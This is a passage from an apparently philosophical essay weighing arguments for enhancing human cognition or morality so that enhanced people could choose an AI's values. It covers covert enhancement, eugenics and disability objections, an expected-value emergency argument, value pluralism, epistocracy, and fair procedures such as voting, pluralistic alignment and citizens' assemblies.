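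Secrecy would also make mistakes much harder to find. If a drug made one person in 1,000 unable to feel anger at injustice, those people could not report a side effect of a treatment they didn't know they had received, and their doctors would look for the cause elsewhere. Governments do keep secrets in emergencies, as Britain did about its codebreakers in the Second World War, and the public could later learn what the codebreakers had done and judge it. But people who learned of a secret moral enhancement programme would have to judge it with minds that the programme had altered.

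The same problem is worse for people who specify an AI's values. If they didn't know they had taken a drug, they could not compare their answers on and off it, and some answers would come to seem obvious to them.

Crutchfield concludes that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert. Someone who accepts his reasoning but is sure that a government must not secretly alter its citizens' morals therefore has a good reason to reject compulsory enhancement. The high stakes of specifying an AI's values make that reason stronger in one respect, because an undetected mistake could become part of the AI's permanent aims.

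### Equality, eugenics and disability

Critics concerned about equality usually worry that rich parents would buy advantages for their children. Zoloth fears that the children of the wealthiest will be "curated" and that poor children won't be able to compete. A public programme could avoid this by paying for everyone, or by enhancing only a few people and treating them more like astronauts, whose unusual training serves others. The second option would still create a small group with extraordinary abilities, which raises the political question of whether they would have any right to decide for the rest of us.

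Fabiano considers a deeper inequality, in moral status. Some philosophers think that enhancement could produce "supra-persons", whose moral status would be higher than ours, as many people think ours is higher than that of mice. Ordinary people might then lose some of their protection when their interests conflicted with those of supra-persons. Fabiano adds that a wonderful future for such beings would not fully satisfy our interest in living in a better society ourselves, because they might not be us in any sense that matters. A gain of 50 IQ points is unlikely to create a higher moral status, since people don't generally think a brilliant physicist has more right to life than a bus driver. But enhanced people might come to think that they mattered more, and an AI that shared this opinion could do great harm.

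Critics also compare genetic enhancement with eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Defenders usually answer that the old eugenics was coercive, whereas modern parents would choose freely and for their own child's benefit. In *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011), Sparrow argued that this difference is smaller than it looks in the work of Harris and Savulescu, who say that parents have a moral obligation to enhance. If parents ought to have the child with the best prospects, their choice will depend partly on other people's prejudices. In a racist society, a child with lighter skin may well have an easier life. Parents who all tried to meet this obligation could end up choosing much the same kind of child, even without a law forcing them to.

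The enhancement argument is in one way closer to the old eugenics than the proposals Sparrow criticised are, because Lena's genome is meant to benefit the public, like the sterilisation laws of the early twentieth century. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had called feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover the operation. Buck's daughter, whom the state's witnesses had judged abnormal as a baby, made the honour roll at school, and later research found no good evidence that Buck herself had any intellectual disability.

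A voluntary programme that stops nobody from having children would avoid the worst of what happened in Buck v. Bell. But the case is a warning about justifying such programmes by public necessity. Holmes and his colleagues thought that society faced a serious danger, relied on experts who were wrong, and allowed the state to sterilise a young woman who could not defend herself. The bodies that called for a moratorium on heritable editing also say that using it for enhancement would echo discredited eugenic ideas.

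Adrienne Asch, a blind bioethicist and disability-rights advocate, made a related objection to prenatal testing in 1999. She argued that parents who reject a future child because of a disability let one trait stand for the whole person, and that much of the difficulty of living with a disability comes from how society treats disabled people. Applied to Lena, the objection would be that the programme lets a high polygenic score stand for a whole child. The programme may also suggest to people with intellectual disabilities that they are the opposite of what the world needs.

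Selecting someone for a task doesn't have to imply that other people are worth less. An orchestra that chooses its violinists by their playing doesn't insult the audience. But a programme that discarded embryos with low scores would be harder to defend in this way than one that trained adult volunteers, because it would be deciding who gets to exist.

Asch's argument also bears on which values an AI is given. In a 1999 study of people with serious disabilities, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger found that about 54 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders often assume that such lives are mostly miserable. A brilliant committee with no disabled members might build that assumption into an AI and tell it to eliminate conditions that many people can live with happily. Including disabled people on the committee would correct this more directly than raising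 everyone's IQ. The danger from AI doesn't weaken this objection, because avoiding a catastrophe doesn't require treating disabled people as worth less.

### The emergency argument

Advocates may accept that some of these objections are sound and argue that the danger is great enough to override them. The emergency argument has four premises:

1. Without enhancement, there is a substantial risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone or ruin the future for good.
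2. Enhancement would reduce this risk.
3. No less objectionable measure would reduce it as much.
4. Preventing the catastrophe matters more than the wrongs that enhancement involves.

Persson and Savulescu argue in this way about what they call "ultimate harm", and Benson-Tilsen writes that he is convinced strong intelligence amplification is the only way forward for humanity. The fourth premise is plausible when the wrong is small. Almost anyone would give one unwilling person a mild sedative if this were certain to save the world. The other three premises are factual, so advocates need evidence for them.

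A formula shows what the evidence would have to establish:

net reduction in risk = *p* × *q* × *f* − *r*

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe without enhancement, *q* is the chance that the programme produces capable people in time, *f* is the fraction of the risk they would remove, and *r* is any new risk from the programme. Suppose *p* is 20 per cent, *q* is 10 per cent and *f* is 25 per cent. The programme then removes 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25, or half a percentage point of risk. With a world population of eight billion, the expected number of lives saved is 40 million, which seems large enough to justify almost anything.

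The same arithmetic applies to the harm. If the programme sped up dangerous AI research and raised the risk by 0.6 percentage points, it would cause eight million more deaths on average than it prevented. All these numbers are invented, and nobody can currently estimate *f* or *r* well enough to say which is larger. Multiplying by eight billion can't replace the missing evidence, because it magnifies errors in the estimates along with the benefits. Fabiano thinks people who rely only on ordinary politics and education to prevent catastrophes are unreasonably confident in them, but also counts moral enhancement as a possible source of extreme risk.

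The case for creating Lena also depends on how much risk would remain after people had tried everything less objectionable. If better institutions, a pause in AI development or help from AI systems first halved *p* to 10 per cent, the same programme would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The argument from necessity has a problem with timing. We usually excuse breaking a rule in an emergency because there is no time to do anything else. A surgeon can operate on an unconscious patient without consent, but not if the patient will wake up in an hour and can safely wait. Lena will be too young to help until about 2056, so the plan works only if humanity has that long. But then it also has time to test treatments on adult volunteers, collect the primate data, debate the plan in public and change the law. The emergency argument for engineering children therefore needs a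 danger that is distant enough for them to grow up but too urgent for the ordinary safeguards.

There could be such a case, since starting 15 years later would also mean finishing 15 years later. To make it, advocates would need good evidence that ordinary researchers were failing because they lacked ability, not because they had too little money, time or cooperation. They would also need to show that enhancement improves the relevant judgement. A trial could test whether adults given a treatment found more hidden flaws in proposed aims for an AI, and people who hadn't taken it could then check those flaws. So far, the best-tested drugs have not improved people's performance on a task that involves packing an imaginary bag.

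The amount of evidence required depends on whom the programme would wrong. Volunteers who understand that a treatment is experimental could reasonably join a trial with little proof that it works, because the trial is meant to find out. Creating a child would require success in adults or strong evidence from animals, as well as independent reviewers with the power to stop the programme. Secret compulsory enhancement could hardly meet any such standard, because the people it was supposed to protect would have no chance to examine the evidence before the enhancement changed how they judged it.

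## Objections from value pluralism

Even if enhancement were safe, legal and voluntary, and enhanced people judged moral questions better than anyone else, they would still need the right to choose an AI's values for the rest of humanity. The authority premise is that they would have this right. Value pluralists have reason to doubt it because they believe there are several basic values, which can conflict and have no single correct ranking. If they are right, even very wise people may find no general answer to whether an AI should put liberty above security. Other philosophers think that knowing the answer would not give anyone the right to impose it.

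### Many values, lasting disagreement and relativism

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas who made value pluralism famous, denied that all good things can coexist. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he writes that complete liberty for wolves means death for lambs. Beyond some point, a society can give the strong more freedom only by giving the weak less protection. He thought such conflicts come from the values themselves, so we cannot even conceive of a world in which nobody has to give up anything good. Values can also conflict within one person, such as a judge who believes in both strict justice and mercy.

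Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2021) distinguishes this from incomparability, which is a relation between options. Two careers are incomparable if neither seems at least as good as the other. People can often compare options without a common unit. For example, nobody has a unit for both friendship and money, but almost everyone can see that it would be wrong to betray a close friend for a pound.

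The entry on Berlin in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three degrees of incommensurability, and each would leave enhanced people with a different task:

- Weak: values have no numerical weights, but they have a fixed order. Enhanced people might discover the order and give it to an AI.
- Moderate: no formula ranks the values, but people can still judge particular cases. Enhanced people might judge well and have no formula to pass on.
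- Radical: nobody can compare the values at all, so choosing between them is a leap. Enhanced people would have nothing to discover.

Everything Berlin wrote is consistent with the moderate version, though some passages suggest the radical one.

In *Public Reason Revisited*, John Rawls says it is normal for a democratic society to contain conflicting religious, philosophical and moral views that are all reasonable. He thought people who reason well will go on disagreeing because the evidence is complicated, moral concepts are vague at the edges, and people's different experiences lead them to weigh the same considerations differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, nearly everyone in Rawls's tradition assumes that such disagreement comes from the ordinary use of reason and not simply from prejudice or selfishness. Rawls's claim is about people rather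 than values. One of the conflicting views could still be true, so a person can accept his claim and reject Berlin's.

Neither Berlin nor Rawls was a relativist. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (1998), a passage from his last essay, Berlin denies that choosing kindness over concentration camps is a matter of taste, like how one takes one's coffee. He thought the number of human values was finite, perhaps 26 or 122, and that anyone with enough imagination could understand why someone else pursued one of them. He could understand how false beliefs might lead a person to Nazism, but still thought that others had to fight it. Rawls held that a just society need not accommodate unreasonable views.

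The encyclopedia's entry on Berlin points out a gap in his argument: understanding someone's values does not prove they are more than tastes, since people can easily understand a preference for black coffee even if it is only a matter of taste. Berlin's better defence is that some values, such as liberty, are good for all human beings whether or not they recognise it, although he never made the basis of this claim clear. The difference between pluralism and relativism matters here because, if values are only tastes, no one can have better moral judgement than anyone else. A pluralist can still say that a person who sees nothing wrong with cruelty judges badly.

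### Reading everyone's messages

Some disputes about an AI's aims are partly about facts, and better reasoning could settle the factual part. Suppose Karin and Joseph sit on a committee choosing the aims of an AI that will protect a country from terrorism, and they have to decide whether it may read everyone's private messages.

Joseph is in favour. In tests, the AI identified 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 1,000, so he thinks anyone it flags is almost certainly guilty. Karin is against because she believes terrorists never discuss their plans in messages, and that reading them would therefore save nobody.

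Both are wrong. If the country has 100 plotters, the AI will flag 99 of them and about 10,000 innocent people:

0.99 × 100 = 99

0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flagged person in 100 is a plotter. Karin learns from other countries' records that such a system would save about 12 lives a year. Greater ability could have helped Joseph notice his mistake, and a greater willingness to look for evidence could have helped Karin notice hers.

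Joseph and Karin now agree on the facts but still disagree about what to do. Joseph thinks saving 12 people a year justifies letting the state read people's messages. Karin thinks people who know the state is reading their messages stop speaking freely, and that no government should have this power even if it uses it well. Further research might bring them closer, for instance by showing how many people would stop criticising the government. But even if they learned everything relevant, they could still give liberty and security different weights.

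According to an essay in Persuasion, the conflicts Berlin had in mind included the one between individual liberty and the security of the community, and he thought both sides worthwhile. *Conflicts of values* (2012) credits him with the insight that nobody could remove all such conflicts without losing something of value. A treatment that stopped Karin caring about privacy would end her argument with Joseph, but only because the committee would have lost someone who saw the value of privacy.

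Many pluralists think a wise person can choose well between values that have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that they appeal to practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for the ability to see what a situation requires. This could help the case for enhancement, since practical wisdom might be an ability that scientists could improve. But the entry warns that practical wisdom can sound like magical vision. Enhanced people who "just saw" that one choice was right could not show why to someone who disagreed.

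Practical wisdom is also poorly suited to specifying values. The entry quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that such wisdom appears over time in individual decisions, not in general principles. An AI's aims have to cover cases that nobody has considered yet. An enhanced judge might decide wisely about one system but be unable to write a rule that would reproduce her judgement in other cases. An AI could try to learn from thousands of her decisions, but it might generalise from a coincidental pattern in them.

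### If there is only one basic value

Monists believe there is one basic value. If that value is well-being, then liberty and security matter only because they contribute to it, and Karin and Joseph are really asking which policy would make people better off. Enhanced researchers might be able to answer that.

Pluralists reply that people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly, which would be strange if they had only chosen more of something over less of the same thing. The philosopher Thomas Hurka answers that regret makes sense even if pleasure is the only value. Someone who gives ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another can regret that the other got none. Monists also say their theory is simpler and explains what makes the items on a pluralist's list valuable. Patricia Marino objects that if there are several values, a theory with only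 one is false and therefore not a better explanation.

A monist also has to show that the basic value is one thing. "Well-being" may be a single word for pleasure, health and achievement, among other things. If so, these can still conflict, because the people in Joseph's country might be healthier and those in Karin's might achieve more. And even if enhanced people correctly concluded that pleasure was the only basic value, millions of reasonable people would disagree, so monism does not answer Rawls's objection.

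### No single direction of improvement

A pill that improved memory would change everyone who took it in the same direction. If there are several basic values, there may be no single direction in which to improve moral judgement. Even someone who understood every value perfectly might then have no single standard for choosing a moral enhancement, which makes it harder to specify values for AI.

For example, one treatment might make people quicker to notice threats to liberty, and another might make them quicker to notice when someone vulnerable is in danger. Each would improve their judgement in one respect, but there might be no fact about which improved it more. A committee given the first treatment would probably side with Karin, and one given the second with Joseph.

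A treatment that sharpened awareness of both threats to liberty and danger seems safer than one that sharpened only one, but a person who became slightly more alert to threats to liberty and vastly more alert to danger might not decide any better than before. This objection draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that values can form wholes in which balance matters. She says that adding pleasure to a life without changing anything else may not make the life better, because the pleasure is out of balance with the rest.

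In 2014 the philosopher David DeGrazia defended moral enhancement against this kind of objection. He proposed that public policy should support only changes that count as improvements on every reasonable moral view. He counts socialists, libertarians and moral conservatives as reasonable, along with followers of the main ethical theories, but not neo-Nazis or defenders of apartheid. His examples are all defects that a treatment might reduce:

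- Failures of motivation: antisocial personality disorder; sadism or delight in cheating people; everyday cynicism, such as not bothering to pay one's fair share; weakness of will; impulsive violence; and refusing to compromise when everyone loses by it.
- Failures of insight: defective empathy; an inability to face unpleasant realities, such as starving children; an inability to find creative solutions when interests and values compete; and an inability to grasp complicated details that matter morally.
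- Serious prejudice against outsiders, which can be a failure of motivation or insight.

This answers the claim that nothing counts as moral progress if people disagree about morality. It would also improve Karin and Joseph's committee. Nobody on it would enjoy spying on people or ignore the effects on an unpopular minority, and its members would understand why most of the people the AI flagged were innocent.

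The ability to find creative solutions would probably help most. A member might suggest that the AI read messages only after a judge had approved a warrant. If this still saved nine of the 12 lives and left almost everyone's messages private, Karin and Joseph might both accept it without deciding whether liberty or security matters more.

But the list helps less once the easy compromises have been made. All reasonable people can want Joseph to care about innocent suspects, but they cannot agree on how many intrusions would be justified to save one of the three remaining lives. DeGrazia's examples also involve raising people to a decent standard, whereas the enhancement argument calls for people whose judgement is well above the present standard. If the main problem is that committees contain cynics and bigots, choosing the members more carefully might solve it.

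DeGrazia admits that "reasonable" is difficult to define without assuming what one wants to prove. He says all reasonable people can agree that the worst conditions on factory farms are morally problematic, but that agreement does not settle more specific questions, such as whether an AI that runs farms should keep hens in cages when barns would make eggs more expensive.

### A narrower range of values

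DeGrazia thinks adults and parents should have more freedom than the state to choose among reasonable moral outlooks. A progressive might choose to increase their compassion for the poor, and a conservative their sense of personal responsibility. Enhancement could then make people's values more varied. But a programme that enhanced a few people for one task would be more likely to make their values alike, because they would probably have the same treatment, teachers and employer.

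A modest drop in the share of people who hold a view can leave it unrepresented on a committee. If 10 per cent of people hold the view, the chance that a random group of 50 includes none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If enhancement, or the choice of whom to enhance, reduced the share to 2 per cent, that chance would rise to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The missing view might be a mistake, or one that others have not yet learned to appreciate.

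Berlin says that nobody before the eighteenth century could have accepted that variety is good, because people assumed there was one truth. He also thinks people gave no credit for sincerity to those who were wrong. If he is correct, a committee of the best minds of 1700 would have given an AI little reason to protect variety or sincerity. Enhanced people may overlook values too, and they will find this harder to notice if they share the same blind spots.

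Schaefer argues that dissent is worth preserving and that attempts to give people the right moral ideas threaten it. Making everyone value disagreement would be self-defeating, he points out, because nobody would then disagree about the value of disagreement. His indirect approach leaves the conclusions to the people enhanced, so it is less likely to produce uniform opinions. But a uniform course in reasoning could still teach every member of a committee to overlook the same things.

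Advocates can reply that agreement is sometimes a sign of progress. Few people now defend slavery, and a committee shouldn't include someone who does just for variety. It would therefore be useful to know why the enhanced people agreed. If they had begun with different values, used different treatments and worked separately, their agreement would be some evidence that they had found good reasons. But if they had all taken the same drug, their agreement might only be an effect of the drug.

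### Expertise and authority

Even people with varied and excellent judgement would need a further justification for ruling others. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones are better. He denies that those people should therefore be in charge. A person who claims authority because of her knowledge may be correct, he says, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

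Political philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy", which is roughly how Viehoff defines it in *Authority and Expertise*. Letting enhanced people decide an AI's values because they knew best would be epistocracy on a very large scale. Voters could remove an elected government that relied on bad experts, but later generations might be unable to change an AI's aims by voting.

Estlund thinks a claim to expertise can justify authority only if it is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), he considers whether graduates or economists should have more political power. He argues that some citizens could reasonably suspect that such a group has failings that cancel out the benefits of its education. This suspicion, whether or not it is correct, is enough in his view to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept the group's authority.

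In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replies that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason for authority than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming the case for democracy it is meant to support. Caplan has a point, because people can also reasonably doubt that a majority should decide. But his reply works only if the claim to know best is true, and the people who have to obey may have no way to check.

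This makes Estlund's objection stronger against enhanced people than against many other experts. Patients can see how often a surgeon's operations succeed, and anyone can test an engineer's bridge by driving a lorry over it. IQ tests could prove that the enhanced people were extremely intelligent, but no test could prove to Karin that they knew how much liberty to give up for security. She would also know that earlier experts had defended eugenics with great confidence.

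Jason Brennan, a philosopher sympathetic to epistocracy, tries to avoid the objection. In the passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he agrees that a nutritionist may not force people to follow a diet just because it would be good for them. He relies instead on the idea that incompetence can disqualify people from having power over others. On this view, enhanced people need not prove their own right to rule if they can show that everyone else is unfit to, a claim close to the shortfall premise.

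Excluding incompetent people differs from giving power to the most competent. Courts turn away jurors who cannot follow a trial, but they do not select the most intelligent of those who remain. To make Brennan's argument support rule by the enhanced, advocates would have to show that only enhanced people meet the minimum standard. They would also have to say who sets that standard, and reasonable people could dispute their answer just as they could dispute a claim to expertise.

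*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection does not defeat every form of epistocracy but does give a more modest reason for caution. The method of choosing may affect which options are available. Enhanced people might pick the best aim they could impose, while an ordinary assembly might pick a slightly worse one from a wider range that includes aims needing public cooperation. If citizens refused to share information with an AI whose aims they had no part in choosing, the enhanced people's choice could turn out worse in practice.

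Estlund does not think all authority depends on consent. His best-known example is a flight attendant who, after a crash, tells passengers how to help the injured. They ought to obey even if they never agreed to, because it would be wrong to refuse. An advocate could say that people should likewise obey anyone who can prevent a catastrophe. But the passengers can see the injured people, whereas reasonable people still disagree about how great the danger from AI is and whether an enhanced committee would reduce it.

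### Deciding in the name of a wiser self

Enhanced people might deny that they were imposing their own views, on the grounds that they had chosen what everyone would choose with more knowledge and better judgement. But such idealised values may differ even among several improved versions of one person.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin accepts that coercing people is sometimes justified for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. He objects when rulers go further and claim that people's "real" selves already want the goal, and that they are therefore not being coerced. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation", because it equates what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. A ruler who believes this claim can ignore every protest and say he is setting people free.

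The enhancement argument does not require that step. The enhanced committee could say openly that it was overriding Karin's wishes for her own good and other people's. But if it told her that a wiser Karin had agreed to have her messages read, it would leave her no way to object, because it would take her disagreement as evidence that she was not yet wise enough.

Berlin connects this danger with monism. He says that people who believe in a single harmony of truths tend to conclude that "those who know should command those who do not". He goes too far if he means that monists must conclude this. A utilitarian can believe that happiness is the only basic value and still oppose rule by experts, because experts with too much power often make people miserable.

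### Enhanced advisers and open access

Enhanced people could advise and leave the decision to others. They might find the error in Joseph's arithmetic, propose the system of warrants, and point out disastrous consequences of an aim that looked harmless. They would then need no authority, and the enhancement argument would not need its last premise.

How well this works depends on whether unenhanced people can check the advice. Joseph can check the calculation once he sees it, even if he could not have worked it out himself. But if the advisers said only that they had thought about liberty for years and that Karin was right, the public could only trust or ignore them. If people always trusted them, the advisers would in effect be deciding. The public could protect itself by consulting enhanced people with opposing views and giving little weight to conclusions that came without reasons.

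Enhancement could also be open to everybody, which would make a permanent ruling group less likely. Huttunen (2019), in *Better decisions through enhancing decision-makers?*, argues that moral enhancement would help democracies make more responsible decisions, but reports the worry that morally enhanced people might disenfranchise the unenhanced even if they were unprejudiced and meant well.

Even if everyone had access to enhancement, some people would refuse it for religious reasons, and others because they distrusted the state or were happy as they were. An AI's aims would affect them as much as anyone else, so they would still need a vote. If a method worked only on embryos, every adult alive when the programme began would also be unenhanced and need a vote. Universal enhancement would not end the dispute between Karin and Joseph either, since both could take the treatment and still disagree.

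### Fair procedures

In a 2020 paper, Iason Gabriel doubts that anyone can find a single true moral theory and get everyone to accept it. He looks instead for fair ways to choose principles despite disagreement, and none of the three he considers requires enhancement.

One response to value pluralism is to start from principles that people with different moral outlooks already share, such as human rights. This would rule out many terrible aims, but it would not settle whether an AI may read private messages to keep people safe. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects both the security of the person and the privacy of correspondence, so someone would still have to decide which takes priority.

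Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Joseph might be less keen to read everyone's messages if he might be one of the 10,000 innocent suspects. In 2023 Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments, in which 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant in a game where some players started with an advantage. Participants who did not know their position more often chose to have the AI help the worst-off player instead of maximising the group's total. The veil reduced self-interest, but participants could choose only from principles the researchers had selected.

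The remaining option is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method. This can fail even if every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three aims for an AI:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Liberty | Security | Equality |
| B | Security | Equality | Liberty |
| C | Equality | Liberty | Security |

A group of three voters might prefer liberty to security, security to equality, and equality to liberty, each by two votes to one. The group would then have no consistent ranking, and the winner could depend on which pair it voted on first. Enhancing the voters would not solve this unless it changed what they valued, so enhanced voters would also need a fair voting rule.

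### Pluralistic alignment and citizens' deliberation

Another approach is to design the AI to represent people's disagreements. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralistic model. An "Overton" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model can adopt a particular outlook on request. A distributional model gives different answers about as often as they occur in some population, so if 60 per cent of people held a view, about 60 per cent of its answers would express it. The paper also reports some evidence that standard alignment training made the distribution of models' answers less representative of the population's.

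Later work supported the concern that models offer too narrow a range of answers. In 2025 Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues studied 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Collecting more votes on a model's answers was not enough to capture this variation, because the answers were too similar to each other. Asking the model for deliberately different answers helped.

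Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured how well models presented a range of views. They showed answers from eight models to 1,209 Americans and asked whether each answer represented their own opinion. A model would score 1 if it represented every group of opinions on a question, and 0 if it represented none. The average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41. These models can probably score higher without anybody becoming more intelligent, but a perfect score would mean only that people recognised their opinions in the answer.

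An AI that describes several opinions can avoid choosing between them, but one that runs a security system must either read Karin's messages or not. It could imitate a divided population by reading 40 per cent of people's messages at random, but that would satisfy neither Karin nor Joseph. The institutions that *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* recommends considering could let people revise the decision later, but someone would still have to make it first.

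Companies have also asked members of the public to help write an AI's principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose statements and vote on them. Anthropic turned the popular ones into principles and trained a model on them. The model did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the company's own principles, and showed less social bias. But the organisers left out statements that divided the public, and so left out the conflicts that Karin and Joseph need to resolve. One of these statements put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare.

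Citizens who meet and hear evidence can sometimes make progress on contested moral questions. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 members of the public and a judge recommended allowing abortion in much wider circumstances, after listening to doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. The following year, 66 per cent of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. Enhanced advisers could likewise make recommendations and leave the decision to voters. AI mediators such as the Habermas Machine might make such discussions cheaper to hold. But deciding whether one country should lift an abortion ban is much simpler than choosing a complete set of aims for an AI that will affect everyone.

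All these methods still rely on the judgement of unenhanced people:

| Method | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|
| Shared human rights | Which rights to include, and which gives way in a conflict |
| Veil of ignorance | Which principles to offer, and how much risk to accept |
| Voting | Who may vote, on which options and under what rule |
| Pluralistic alignment | Which opinions are reasonable, and what the AI should do when it must act on one |
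| Citizens' deliberation | Whom to invite, which evidence to show them, and how to turn their conclusions into aims |

### When a fair procedure chooses a disastrous aim

Advocates of enhancement can accept that these procedures are fair but argue that they are still not good enough. If everyone voted to make an AI minimise suffering, and nobody noticed that it could do so by painlessly killing them all, the vote would be fair but could still lead to everyone's death. In a later paper, Estlund supports part of this reply by arguing that defenders of democracy cannot easily avoid having to show that it makes at least adequate decisions.

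Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much the quality of individual judgement can matter in a group decision. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a proposed aim has a fatal flaw, and it does. If each person has a 45 per cent chance of seeing the flaw, independently of the others, the majority has only about a 16 per cent chance of being right. If each has a 55 per cent chance, the majority's chance rises to about 84 per cent. A modest improvement in everyone's judgement could therefore change the likely outcome from disaster to safety.

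But the calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If one treatment gave all 101 voters the same blind spot, they might do no better than a single person. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether an aim would lead an AI to kill everyone. There may be no correct answer to how many lives would justify reading everyone's messages, so better judgement might not make a majority any more reliable on that question.

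Ordinary voters can also improve their chances without enhancement. A fatal flaw is often easier to recognise than to find, so a public vote could work well if a small number of people, enhanced or not, first searched for flaws and explained what they found. Voters could also refuse to give an AI any aim that later generations could not change.

The hardest case for a democracy would be one in which enhanced people warned that an aim was fatal but could not explain why to anyone else. If the public could safely wait, it could delay the decision while other experts, enhanced by different methods, checked the warning independently. If it could not wait, it would have to decide whether to trust people whose reasons it could not follow, and Karin could reasonably fear either answer.
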